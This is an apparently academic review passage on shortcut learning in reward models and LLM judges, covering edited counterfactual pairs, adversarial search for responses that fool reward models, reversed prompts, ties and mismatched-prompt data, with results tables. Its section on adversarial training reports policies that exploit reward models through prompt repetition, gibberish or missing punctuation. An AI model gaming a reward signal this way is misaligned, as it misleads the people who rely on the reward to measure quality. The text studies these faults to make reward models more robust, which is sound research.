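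They trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria, on both the original single-response task and the new task of choosing between the two responses. At test time, the judge saw one response. The table gives macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally.

| Criterion | Untrained | Single responses only | Pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds like AI | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 74.2 |
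| Criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 91.3 |
| Harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 99.6 |
| Made-up tool parameters | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone barely helped, because a judge can learn which of two responses is better without learning whether either is good enough. Training on both pairs and single responses beat training on single responses alone on every criterion, although the gain on harmful content was within the variation between test runs. The judge trained on both averaged 11.8 points more than Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of the larger models tested, which had no training on these labels. It scored lower than Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT 5.6 on tool parameters.

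The 2.5-point average gain over single responses is less certain than it looks. Each result comes from one training run, so the reported variation doesn't include differences between runs. The combined judge also saw nearly twice as many examples. For correctness, the same question can appear in both the training and test sets with different answers. If the training set has the right answer, the method writes a wrong one, which may closely resemble the wrong answer in the test set. That resemblance would help only the judge that trains on pairs.

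Zangooei and colleagues attribute the gain to the way the two tasks combine. Take any one direction in which training can move the weights. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the best positions for the single-response task and the pairwise task, let h₁ and h₂ measure how sharply each loss rises away from its best position, and let *w* be the share of single-response examples. Joint training settles near

(w h₁ θ₁ + (1 − w) h₂ θ₂) / (w h₁ + (1 − w) h₂).

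If the two responses in a pair differ only on the criterion, the pairwise loss is flat along directions that represent style or length, so h₂ is close to zero and the single responses determine how the judge treats those features. The researchers consider this an advantage because the pairs don't change that treatment. But the pairs also would not directly correct a style shortcut the judge had learned from the single responses.

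In practice the pairs are far from minimal. The paper's worked example is a query about how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response is 33 words of crude advice, and the new one is a 48-word refusal that offers help with personal safety. They differ in length, tone, content and stock phrases, so a judge could tell them apart by looking for "I cannot". The audit checks whether the label is right but doesn't check the size of the edit.

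### Searching for responses that fool the model

Edits test features that a person or a language model has thought to change. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead search for whatever a particular reward model gets wrong. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy that attacks the target model r₁, with a second reward model r₂ as a rough check on quality. The attacking policy earns

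r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y)

if r₁ scores the response above its average for ordinary responses to that prompt, and much less otherwise. The researchers set λ at around 10, so the policy looks for responses that r₂ scores very badly and r₁ still rates above average.

The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models of the time. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B gave high scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the attack had produced a worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs, respectively. A judge based on Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, so some of these responses may also mislead judges.

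The attacks become training data without any human labels. The researchers keep a response if r₁ scores it above average and the disagreement between the two models is at least 1.96 standard deviations above normal. They then pair it, as the rejected response, with a better-than-average ordinary response. The strict threshold matters because disagreement doesn't reliably indicate low quality in ordinary responses. In a simulation where another reward model's scores stood in for true quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among attack responses (−0.70).

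Two rounds of adding about 1,000 such pairs and retraining stopped the attack from working. Policies trained against the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. Their peak quality was only slightly higher in the simulation, and the reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The main benefit is that the reward model withstands longer optimisation, which a fixed benchmark hardly measures.

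Using more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the policy worse, probably because the attacks resemble one another. The method also misses any response that both reward models overrate, so a shortcut learned from shared training data could remain. It takes three times as much computing time as ordinary training. Attacks on one reward model seldom worked on another, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each new model.

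Some methods combine search with editing. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes prompts that give a language model two responses with their scores. The language model must then make the lower-scoring response better than the other, or the higher-scoring one worse, by changing a single named attribute.

### What the editor adds to the data

A reward model may learn to recognise the editor's writing instead of the feature that the editor changed. In the training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, GPT-4o rewrites only the rejected response, so a reward model could fit every edited pair by rejecting text that sounds like GPT-4o. Their bias test could not detect this shortcut, because GPT-4o wrote both responses in each test pair. Having GPT-4o rewrite both responses in the training pairs too would reduce the risk.

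Crome has some protection because the edited response wins when it is an upgrade and loses when it is a degradation. But the filter can upset that balance. If it keeps 40% of upgrades and 20% of degradations, the edited response wins two thirds of the remaining pairs. Zangooei and colleagues start with equal numbers of passing and failing responses, so their synthetic response should win about half the time. A developer can check the balance by counting how often the edited response wins in the final data, and can train a classifier to test how easily a model could identify that response.

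Edits also change length. In Crome's global warming example, the accuracy upgrade adds an explanation of how the gases warm the planet and the clarity degradation deletes one, so the better answer is longer in both pairs. The conciseness degradation pads the answer with repetition, so the better answer is shorter. Whether the edits favour long or short answers overall depends on which attributes the oracle names and which edits pass the filter, so a developer should compare the lengths of preferred and rejected answers separately for each attribute.

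Automatic checks miss some of these side effects. The checking model has to confirm that an edit changes only one attribute. In the example, it rejected one conciseness upgrade but passed the clarity edit, even though deleting the explanation also made the answer less complete. The label on that pair is still right because the original is better, but it is less certain what the reward model learns from it.

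Filtering out pairs that the baseline model already ranks correctly and confidently can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose 10 of 100 edits fail to make the intended difference, and the baseline confidently ranks 70% of the other 90 correctly. Crome's filter would discard those 63 easy pairs but keep most of the failures, because the baseline scores two equally good answers about the same. About 27 good pairs and 10 bad ones would remain, so the error rate would rise from 10% to 27%. It is therefore essential to check the edits before filtering, as Crome does, and developers should also have people inspect a sample of what the filter keeps.

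Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If an auditor wrongly accepts 5% of bad pairs and the editor can't write a good counterpart for an item, that item still has a 14% chance of getting through within three attempts. Requiring the same verdict in both orders, as Zangooei and colleagues do, removes many errors caused by position, but not errors the auditor makes in both orders.

*DynaCF* makes surface edits with fixed rules, such as simple substitutions, instead of a free-form editor. Each edit has to stay close to the original and, in mathematics and code, preserve key elements such as numbers. These rules cause fewer unintended changes, but they work mainly for surface edits. A substitution rule can remove a stock phrase from an explanation, but making the explanation subtly wrong usually requires an editor that understands it.

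## Reversing the question so that the other response wins

A reward model can learn to recognise good-looking responses without checking them against the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much four reward models for mathematics depend on the question. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and were trained on solutions individually labelled right or wrong. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The researchers then repeated the selection with the question deleted, and again with the question replaced by one from a different problem. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four test sets.

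| Reward model (number of candidates) | No selection | Question shown | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B (16) | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B (16) | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions (8) | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, scores each step (8) | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the Llama model that scores whole solutions kept 7.4 of the 10.4 points it gained from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

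In the last column, however, a wrong question wiped out the whole gain for both Llama models, so they do use the question when they have one. Changing the numbers in a question also altered the scores more than deleting the question did. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers from the problem, so a careful human could also find many errors without seeing the question. Since every candidate was an attempt at the same problem, the question seldom determined which was best.

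Ordinary preference data have the same limitation. Both responses usually address the prompt, and the better one would often still be better if the prompt changed slightly. Training on a dataset teaches a model to use the prompt only if some of the labels depend on the prompt.

### What a reversed pair rules out

Polarity flipping keeps two responses fixed and reverses the prompt, question or criterion so that the other response wins. For example, the two responses might be a short explanation of the tides in simple words and a long one with equations. The short one wins if the prompt asks for something a child can follow, and the long one wins if an oceanographer is asking.

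Call the prompts x₁ and x₂ and the responses *a* and *b*, with *a* winning under x₁ and *b* under x₂. Suppose a reward model's score is a sum of one part that depends on the prompt and one that depends on the response, r(x, y) = f(x) + g(y). Then

r(x₁, a) − r(x₁, b) = g(a) − g(b) = r(x₂, a) − r(x₂, b).

The prompt's part cancels, so the same response scores higher under both prompts, and the model is right exactly once. If g(a) = g(b), the model has to guess and is again right half the time on average. The proof holds however complicated *g* is, so it also covers features that nobody has identified. To rank both cases correctly, a model needs

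r(x₁, a) − r(x₁, b) − r(x₂, a) + r(x₂, b) > 0,

and this quantity is zero for every score of the form f(x) + g(y). The model therefore has to use an interaction, meaning that the value it gives a response must depend on the prompt.

Training on both cases also removes the incentive to learn *g*, because any gap between g(a) and g(b) raises the loss on one case more than it lowers the loss on the other. Swap augmentation removes a position bonus in the same way.

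Polarity flipping also avoids the overcorrection that equalising average lengths can cause, because it can remove correlation leakage as well as mean bias. If the technical explanation is longer, the winner is longer under one prompt and shorter by the same amount under the other, so the average length difference between winner and loser is zero. The length difference also has zero correlation with the core feature, provided that the winner suits its prompt equally well in both cases.

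Judges that read both responses can also use position as a shortcut, so their training data need both display orders. In the table below, the starting data contain only the oceanographer's prompt, with the technical explanation first. "Both orders" adds the reversed display order, "both prompts" adds the reversed question, and the last column has all four combinations of prompt and order.

| Rule | Starting data | Both orders | Both prompts | Both orders and both prompts |
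|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only: choose the first response | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Response only: choose the one that sounds expert | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Length only: choose the longer one | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Prompt only: choose the first if the prompt mentions an oceanographer, otherwise the second | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Keyword and length: choose the longer if the prompt mentions an oceanographer, otherwise the shorter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
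| Choose the explanation that suits the reader | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the prompt alone leaves the prompt-only rule at 100%, because with a fixed display order the word "oceanographer" reveals the winner's slot.

### The rule that survives

The keyword-and-length rule uses both the prompt and the responses, so the proof doesn't exclude it. It never checks whether a child could follow the explanation, and it would choose a short string of jargon for a six-year-old.

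Crossing a second feature defeats this rule. The designer adds a second pair, with a long explanation in simple words and a short one with equations. The simple explanation is still better for the child, and the technical one is still better for the oceanographer. Under both prompts, the keyword-and-length rule picks the right response in the original pair and the wrong one in the new pair, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

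Length is only one possible shortcut. The model might instead link "oceanographer" to equations or headings, and controlling for each extra feature doubles the number of explanations needed. Varying length, format, tone and reading level independently takes 16 explanations per topic, so in practice a designer would write a random selection of the combinations.

Varied wording weakens the keyword half of the rule. Some prompts can describe the reader without using the word "child", as in "my six-year-old asked me why the beach disappeared". If only one prompt in five contains the keyword, a model that follows the rule and guesses on the other prompts is right 60% of the time. Other prompts can contain the keyword but call for the opposite response, as in "my child is asleep, so I finally have time for the equations". A model that handles all of these variations has come close to learning the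 intended relation.

The rule is harder to remove when the prompts ask for a "concise" or a "detailed" answer, because "concise means pick the shorter" is close to the word's actual meaning. It fails only if the shorter response leaves out something the user needs. The designer can add pairs like this, in which the shorter response loses even when the prompt asks for concision. But the longer response wins those pairs under both prompts, so a model can choose correctly without using the prompt. They should therefore make up only a small part of the data.

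### Negated claims in an argument test

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, used this method to explain why BERT did surprisingly well at a task about arguments. The model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two premises connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% scored by untrained people.

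BERT still reached 71% in its best run when it was given only the two premises, without the claim or the reason. One clue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two premises in 64% of the examples. Choosing that premise was right 61% of the time.

The task was easy to reverse because its creators had written each wrong premise to support the opposite claim. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the premise about redirecting becomes the right one. Niven and Kao added a copy of every test example with the claim negated and the label reversed. Each premise was then right once and wrong once, and BERT's best score fell to 53%, with an average of 50%.

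They try to account for BERT's full 77% by adding up the gains from showing it the reason and the claim separately. That sum is shaky because it compares the best runs of different models and assumes the cues don't overlap. The reversed test is much stronger evidence that BERT was ignoring the claim.

Training on the reversed examples had mixed results. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, had already tried adding the opposite claims to the training set. Its small neural models then did no better than guessing, probably because the two claims often differ by only one negation, which those models couldn't use. Niven and Kao mention in a footnote that training BERT on negated data raised its accuracy above chance, but they attribute the improvement to patterns that hold across claims and premises together. These patterns are an early real example of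 the surviving rule. For instance, a model might learn to choose the premise without "not" when the claim contains "not". To keep models from relying on these combined patterns, Niven and Kao made them differ between the training and test data.

### Similar questions with different answers

A question can be reversed without negating it. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in the subtractive colour model (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second asks for those in the additive model (red, green and blue), so each response wins under its own prompt.

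The researchers took prompts and preferred responses from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the prompts were and kept pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, which were close but unlikely to mean the same thing. They then trained reward models on the same four datasets, starting from LLaMA-7B.

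They measured response consistency, which is how often the model scores the matching response above the other one for a given prompt. They also measured instruction consistency, which is how often the model scores a response higher with its own prompt than with the similar one.

| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary preference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
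| With the proposed remedy | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Further training on contrast-format examples | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| Humans | 82.8% | 81.7% | |

The standard model scored close to chance on both measures, though it scored 76% on the ordinary test. The instruction score is weak evidence of a fault, because any amount that a prompt adds to both responses' scores doesn't affect the usual loss. A model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still give scores that can't be meaningfully compared across prompts. The 53.6% for choosing between two responses to one prompt is stronger evidence, because the model was trained to do that task.

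Shen and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing words in the training responses with synonyms and, at test time, averaging each score with the scores of similar training examples. This helped only a little, perhaps because neither step encourages the model to use the prompt. Training on examples in the contrast format does encourage that, and it helped more, but they call the comparison unfair because the training and test examples had the same form.

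The gain carried over to a policy. Shen and colleagues trained two policies on questions from the Stack Exchange sites, one with the standard reward model and one with a reward model whose training included contrast-format examples. Human raters scored answers to 500 questions, and average usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%. Relevance and factual accuracy barely changed. LLaMA-7B is now an old and weak model, so the near-chance scores are weak evidence about current reward models. The comparison between the two tests is still useful because it shows that a reward model can do well on an ordinary preference test while failing to use the prompt.

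### Putting reversals into the training data

*SALMON* (2023) describes a reward model that takes written principles as input along with the prompt. The policy generates two responses and judges which of them better follows each principle. For each training prompt, the developers draw a random set of principles and negate some of them, so a response that wins for being concise can lose when that principle is negated. Negating one principle doesn't always reverse the label, because the others still count. The design therefore weakens shortcuts that depend only on the response, but doesn't fully balance them out. Any shortcut that survives is also likely to rely on the word "not".

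The Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) contain more than 20,000 examples, each with a prompt, a context and a preference between two responses. Every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference, so the datasets are fully balanced and a model cannot predict the label from the prompt and responses alone. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples through a series of prompts meant to ensure that people would agree with the labels. Aiming for agreement also made the right response rather easy to identify once the context is known, so high accuracy on these data doesn't show that a model can handle subtle reversals.

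The same idea can be applied to length, which usually acts as a shortcut. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) starts from 3,200 preference pairs and adds explicit length limits to the prompts. A response that breaks the limit loses, even if it won originally. This produces 5,954 new pairs, and the original winner loses in 1,083 of them (18%). The researchers then train policies with DPO on the original and new pairs together.

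The reported counts don't quite fit together. If the length limits are maximums, adding one can reverse a pair only when the original winner is longer than the loser. The paper lists 1,894 pairs with a longer winner and 1,083 with a shorter one. It also reports exactly 1,083 reversals, so the two counts may be switched.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a later survey, reports that the trained models broke length limits much less often than models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 and did no worse on standard tasks. This shows that the trained models learned to follow limits, but not that they lost a general preference for long answers. By the original paper's counts, the longer response wins in 64% of the original pairs that differ by at least ten words, and those pairs remain in the training data without a limit. A model could fit the whole mixture by counting words when the prompt gives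 a limit and preferring length when it doesn't. Fixing that would require reversals among prompts with no stated limit, such as questions that clearly need one sentence and questions that clearly need a page.

### Tests of current reward models

*RMGAP* extends the reversal to four responses. The responses in each of its 1,097 items differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and a language model wrote a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal response is matched with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per item.

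A rule that uses only the responses ranks them the same way under every prompt, so it picks the best of the four 25% of the time and gets 50% of the pairwise comparisons right, whatever feature it uses. Current models clearly use the prompt, but not reliably. Among 24 reward models and judges, the best pairwise accuracy was 70.0%, from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the best score for picking one response out of four was 49.3%, from Qwen3-235B acting as a judge.

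*RMGAP* also counts how often a model ranks the four responses identically under all three wordings of a prompt. Skywork did so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B 16%. This number is only useful alongside accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt would score 100%. The prompts may also contain a clue, because their writer sees the target response and might borrow its words. A rule that counts shared words would then beat chance, which a designer can check by scoring such a rule on the finished data.

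A different test reverses a user's past choices. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that read four earlier comparisons by a user and then predict which of two new responses that user would prefer. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history without changing any of the text. To ensure that the correct prediction reversed, they kept a changed history only if every simulated user who fitted it would prefer the other response. The models' predictions stayed the same in 86% of cases.

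The training results explain part of this. One dataset had two kinds of simulated user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty. A model that didn't see the history scored about 50% even on its training data, so the responses alone did not reveal the labels. With the history, accuracy on the training data rose to 97% for a small Qwen model and nearly 100% for a small Llama model, but on new prompts the same models scored 53% and 52%. They had fit the training data using something in the history other than the user's choices. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on cues such as which questions the history contained.

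After balanced labels removed the response-only rule, the models learned a different shortcut. Instructing them to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help, but changing how they use the history did. The researchers' method turns each past comparison into a small change in the model's weights, and swapping the labels reverses the direction of that change. With this method, swapping the labels changed the predictions in 78% of cases, and accuracy on the two-user dataset rose to about 75%. The models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so larger ones might learn to use the labels from data alone.

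These percentages count only changes of winner, so they can miss a partial response to the reversal. Let d₁ and d₂ be the score lead of response *a* over *b* before and after the reversal. Half their difference measures the effect of the reversal, and half their sum measures a fixed preference for *a*. If the leads are 3 and 1, the model picks *a* both times and is right half the time, like a model that ignores the reversal. But the reversal lowered the lead by 2, and the model failed because its fixed preference for *a* was too strong.

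### Reversal also tests reading

A model can fail on a reversed question because it misread the question or has a habit of giving one answer. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures whether judges change their verdicts when the wording of a question changes, but a reversed question spoiled an earlier version of the benchmark. Most of the factuality questions asked whether a statement was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors. The benchmark counted a judge as inconsistent if it correctly answered "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The error rate was almost the same for every judge, which led the researchers to suspect the benchmark rather than the judges.

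The new version no longer includes the reversed question, because understanding a reversal is a different skill from giving stable verdicts. A designer of training data can keep reversed questions and convert every answer to a common form, such as which response won. Asking "Which response is worse?" and having the judge name one is safer than asking for "yes" or "no", because "Response A" refers to the same text whether or not the question is reversed.

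Another fault in a rebuilt version was that a script rotated through the question templates in step with the alternation between true and false statements, so the template revealed the answer. Reversed wordings could leak labels in the same way, so a designer who adds them should check that each wording appears equally often with each answer.

Rewording the question without reversing it also changes some verdicts. Across 25 judges, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording lowered agreement by 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task, after they subtracted the judges' disagreement with themselves on identical prompts. A test based on reversals should therefore include ordinary paraphrases for comparison.

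Yes–no questions introduce their own biases. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten frontier models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. A consistent model that says "yes" to one question should say "no" to the other. If it doesn't, the cause could be a preference for a word, for the option printed first, or for agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these by also reversing the printed order and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

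With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 points less likely to choose a course of action when "yes" stood for it than when "no" did. The word accounted for 70 of those points and the printed position for 21. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary yes–no reversal, with a gap of 8 points. With neutral labels, however, it showed a strong tendency (0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1) to affirm whichever statement it was asked about. A yes–no test can't separate that tendency from a reaction to the word "yes", so a model can pass a balanced test and still have a large bias.

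Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a similar effect in questions about whether to use a tool. They built groups of four questions by pairing each of two tools with each of two situations. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a very wet one, while a dehumidifier does the reverse. Most of the open models they tested said "yes" too rarely. They then asked 16 of these models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four models, nearly all of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". The other twelve remained cautious under both wordings, so their reluctance to act was real.

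Reversals that are hard to understand can also create a new bias. Suppose a model gives the right response a lead of 2 under the original question but only 1 under the negated one. Adding a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the response that wins under the negated question makes both leads 1.5 and lowers the average loss from 0.22 to 0.20. If the shorter response usually wins under negated questions, training will therefore teach the model to prefer short responses. A designer can avoid this by using two equally plain prompts, like those for the child and the oceanographer, or by making sure that long and short responses win equally often under the harder wording.

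## Tied pairs and mismatched prompts

Reversing a question makes each response win once and lose once, but it requires a second prompt for which the other response is better. A tie pair needs only one prompt, because training moves the model towards giving each response a 50% chance of winning.

As with Crome's ties, the loss averages over the two possible labels and is smallest when both responses get the same score. The log loss pushes harder when the model's prediction is wrong, so the two labels don't cancel out when the scores differ. Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two equally good responses 2 higher. A label favouring the longer response pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.12, and a label favouring the shorter one pushes it down with a strength of 0.88, so the average is a downward push of 0.38. Because the responses are equally good, the gap must come from surface features,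 and training has to close it by reducing the weight on them.

For a tied pair, a developer can set the target probability to 50%, include the pair twice with a different winner each time, or pick the winner at random. All three have the same effect on average. The last two work with unmodified training code, though a large model could memorise random labels over many training passes.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

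Liu and colleagues built the training data for RRM by mixing up prompts and responses. For each prompt, they took its own winner and loser, plus the winners and losers of two other prompts chosen at random. These six responses form 15 pairs, which get their labels from three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
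- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie with a target of 50%.

Eight of the pairs fall under the second rule and six under the third, so each original pair yields 14 new ones. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and expected most of the new ones to be too easy to add much to training. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. This left about a third of that half, for a total of 2.4 million pairs including the originals.

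The second rule produces reversed pairs without anyone having to write them. If response *a* belongs to prompt x₁ and response *b* to x₂, then *a* is preferred under x₁ and *b* under x₂. Before filtering, any rule that ignores the prompt is therefore right only half the time, as with polarity flipping.

The filter then shifts the data against the ordinary model's shortcuts. A model that scores longer responses higher makes more mistakes when the borrowed response is longer, so the filter keeps more of those pairs. The winner was longer about 60% of the time in the original data, but in the final data winners were slightly shorter than losers on average. Liu and colleagues describe the new data as better calibrated. Such filtering can also overcorrect, as with the earlier example of the curator who discarded pairs with longer winners.

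To check the effect on a known shortcut, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses and retrained both reward models. They then randomly added the phrase to some of a policy's responses and had each model pick the best of several. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often.

### What RRM gains

RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 3.5 points, with a large gain on Chat-Hard and a loss on Reasoning.

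| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat-Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to rank responses from Gemma-2-9b-it, then trained Gemma on those rankings with DPO. The next table gives the resulting policies' scores on two benchmarks judged by a language model. MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval-2 measures how often the policy's response beats one from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate estimates the win rate with the effect of length removed. ODIN is an earlier reward model that learns separate scores for length and quality and uses only the quality score.

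| Reward model used | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |

The 19-point gain in the length-controlled win rate mostly reflects shorter responses. The raw win rate rose by only about two points, so the RRM policy won about as often as the ordinary one while writing responses almost 30% shorter. ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved 15 of the 19 points. RRM improved the raw win rate more when it picked the best of 64 responses, raising it from 57.6% to 63.0%.

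Removing the ties hardly changed the results, so these gains are evidence that mismatched prompts help, but not that ties do. The ties may have added little because the pairs under the second rule already penalise ignoring the prompt.

### What matching the topic would achieve

A model could get all the new pairs right by checking only whether each response is about the prompt. For example, a model that adds 5 to the score of any on-topic response and ignores everything else would give the right response a 99% chance under the second rule and each response in a tie exactly 50%. On the original pairs, where both responses are on topic, it would do no better than guessing. The new pairs therefore teach the model to notice the topic, but it can learn which of two relevant responses is better only from the original pairs.

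In those original pairs, the longer response still wins as often as before. A model that checks the topic first and then prefers the longer of two relevant responses would therefore fit the whole dataset well. Crome's ties on unrelated prompts leave the same gap. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their data remove any influence of artifacts on the label, but they define artifacts as depending on the responses alone. The proof doesn't cover a preference for length that applies only to relevant responses, because that preference also depends on the prompt.

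The shorter responses from the RRM policy suggest that the model did not learn this rule. It seems to have learned to give length less weight in general, although the new pairs required this only for irrelevant responses. Taking the mismatched responses from similar prompts instead of random ones would make them harder to reject by topic alone. For example, if a prompt asks about subtractive primary colours, a list of additive ones is a much better test than a recipe.

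The second rule also assumes that an on-topic loser is always better than a borrowed response. Liu and colleagues argue that the loser is usually acceptable because a language model wrote it for that prompt. The assumption fails for some harmful requests. If a user asks how to poison someone and the loser explains how, a refusal borrowed from another dangerous prompt is clearly better, but the rule labels it as worse. The third rule has a similar fault because it labels a borrowed refusal and a borrowed recipe as equally good answers to the same request.

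The training data included about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, so such cases probably occurred. The filter would tend to keep them, because an ordinary reward model that ranks the refusal higher contradicts the wrong label. RRM's Safety score still rose by more than five points, so the errors were either rare or outweighed by other benefits.

The assumption may have done more harm on Reasoning, where accuracy fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. Accuracy may have fallen because a wrong solution wins every comparison with a borrowed response, and many of the new pairs therefore reward relevance without correctness. A developer could avoid both problems by pairing each prompt's winner only with the winners of other prompts. Rules that ignore the prompt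 would still be right only half the time, and no bad response would win.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues use ties in which both responses answer the prompt. In their tie training, the two responses share core features but differ in surface features, and one is labeled the winner at random. They add these ties to the dataset as ordinary preference pairs and leave the DPO loss unchanged.

Random labels make the average feature difference across the ties zero, so the ties add nothing to μ, the average difference between winners and losers. They do add to Σ, which measures how much the two responses in a pair differ on each feature. If α is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture and Σ_tie is the equivalent of Σ for the ties, the weights settle where

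[Σ + ((1 − α)/α) Σ_tie] θ = (2/β) μ.

Only the surface features differ within a tie, so Σ_tie is zero outside the surface entries. Ties therefore act like a penalty on surface weights alone. This avoids the problem in the earlier two-feature example, where an ordinary penalty on large weights moved weight from the core feature to the surface one.

The table returns to that example and adds one tie for each ordinary pair, with a surface difference of one unit.

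| Winners' average surface lead | Core weight, without ties | Surface weight, without ties | Core weight, with ties | Surface weight, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 0.02 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.107 | −0.053 | 0.091 | −0.023 |

In the first row, the surface weight falls by more than half. The core weight rises because the core feature now accounts for some of the labels that the surface feature used to explain. In the second row, the surface weight was already zero, and the ties change nothing. In the last row, where equal average lengths led to overcorrection, ties reduce the penalty on length. Ties move the surface weight towards zero whether it is positive or negative, so a developer doesn't need to know which way the model is biased.

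The surface weight never reaches zero, because the ordinary pairs still favour the surface feature. In the first row, it is 0.02 / (0.75 + k), where *k* is the number of ties per ordinary pair times the square of their surface difference. If ties make up 10% of the data, the weight falls only to 0.023, and even at 90% it is 0.002. Doubling the ties' surface difference lowers the weight as much as using four times as many ties, from 0.011 to 0.004 in the equal mixture.

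This shrinkage is guaranteed when there is only one surface feature. When there are several, a tie directly discourages reliance only on the features that differ between its two responses, and Moya and colleagues' theorem needs an extra assumption to rule out badly chosen ties.

### Who decides that two responses are equal

These calculations assume that the tied responses are equally good. If the same biased annotators who label the ordinary pairs also identify the ties, the ties may not help. Annotators with the weights in the first row, 0.067 and 0.027, would call two responses tied if one were a unit longer and 0.4 units worse. The model trained on their labels has the same weights, so it already gives both responses the same score. Adding any number of these ties leaves the surface weight at 0.027.

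Ties therefore correct a bias only if whoever judges equality is less biased than whoever labelled the preferences. A developer could ask annotators to spend more time on the ties, or start from one response and change only its surface features. Moya and colleagues say the quality difference only has to be small compared with the surface difference. They leave open how much error the method can tolerate.

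### The hotel experiment

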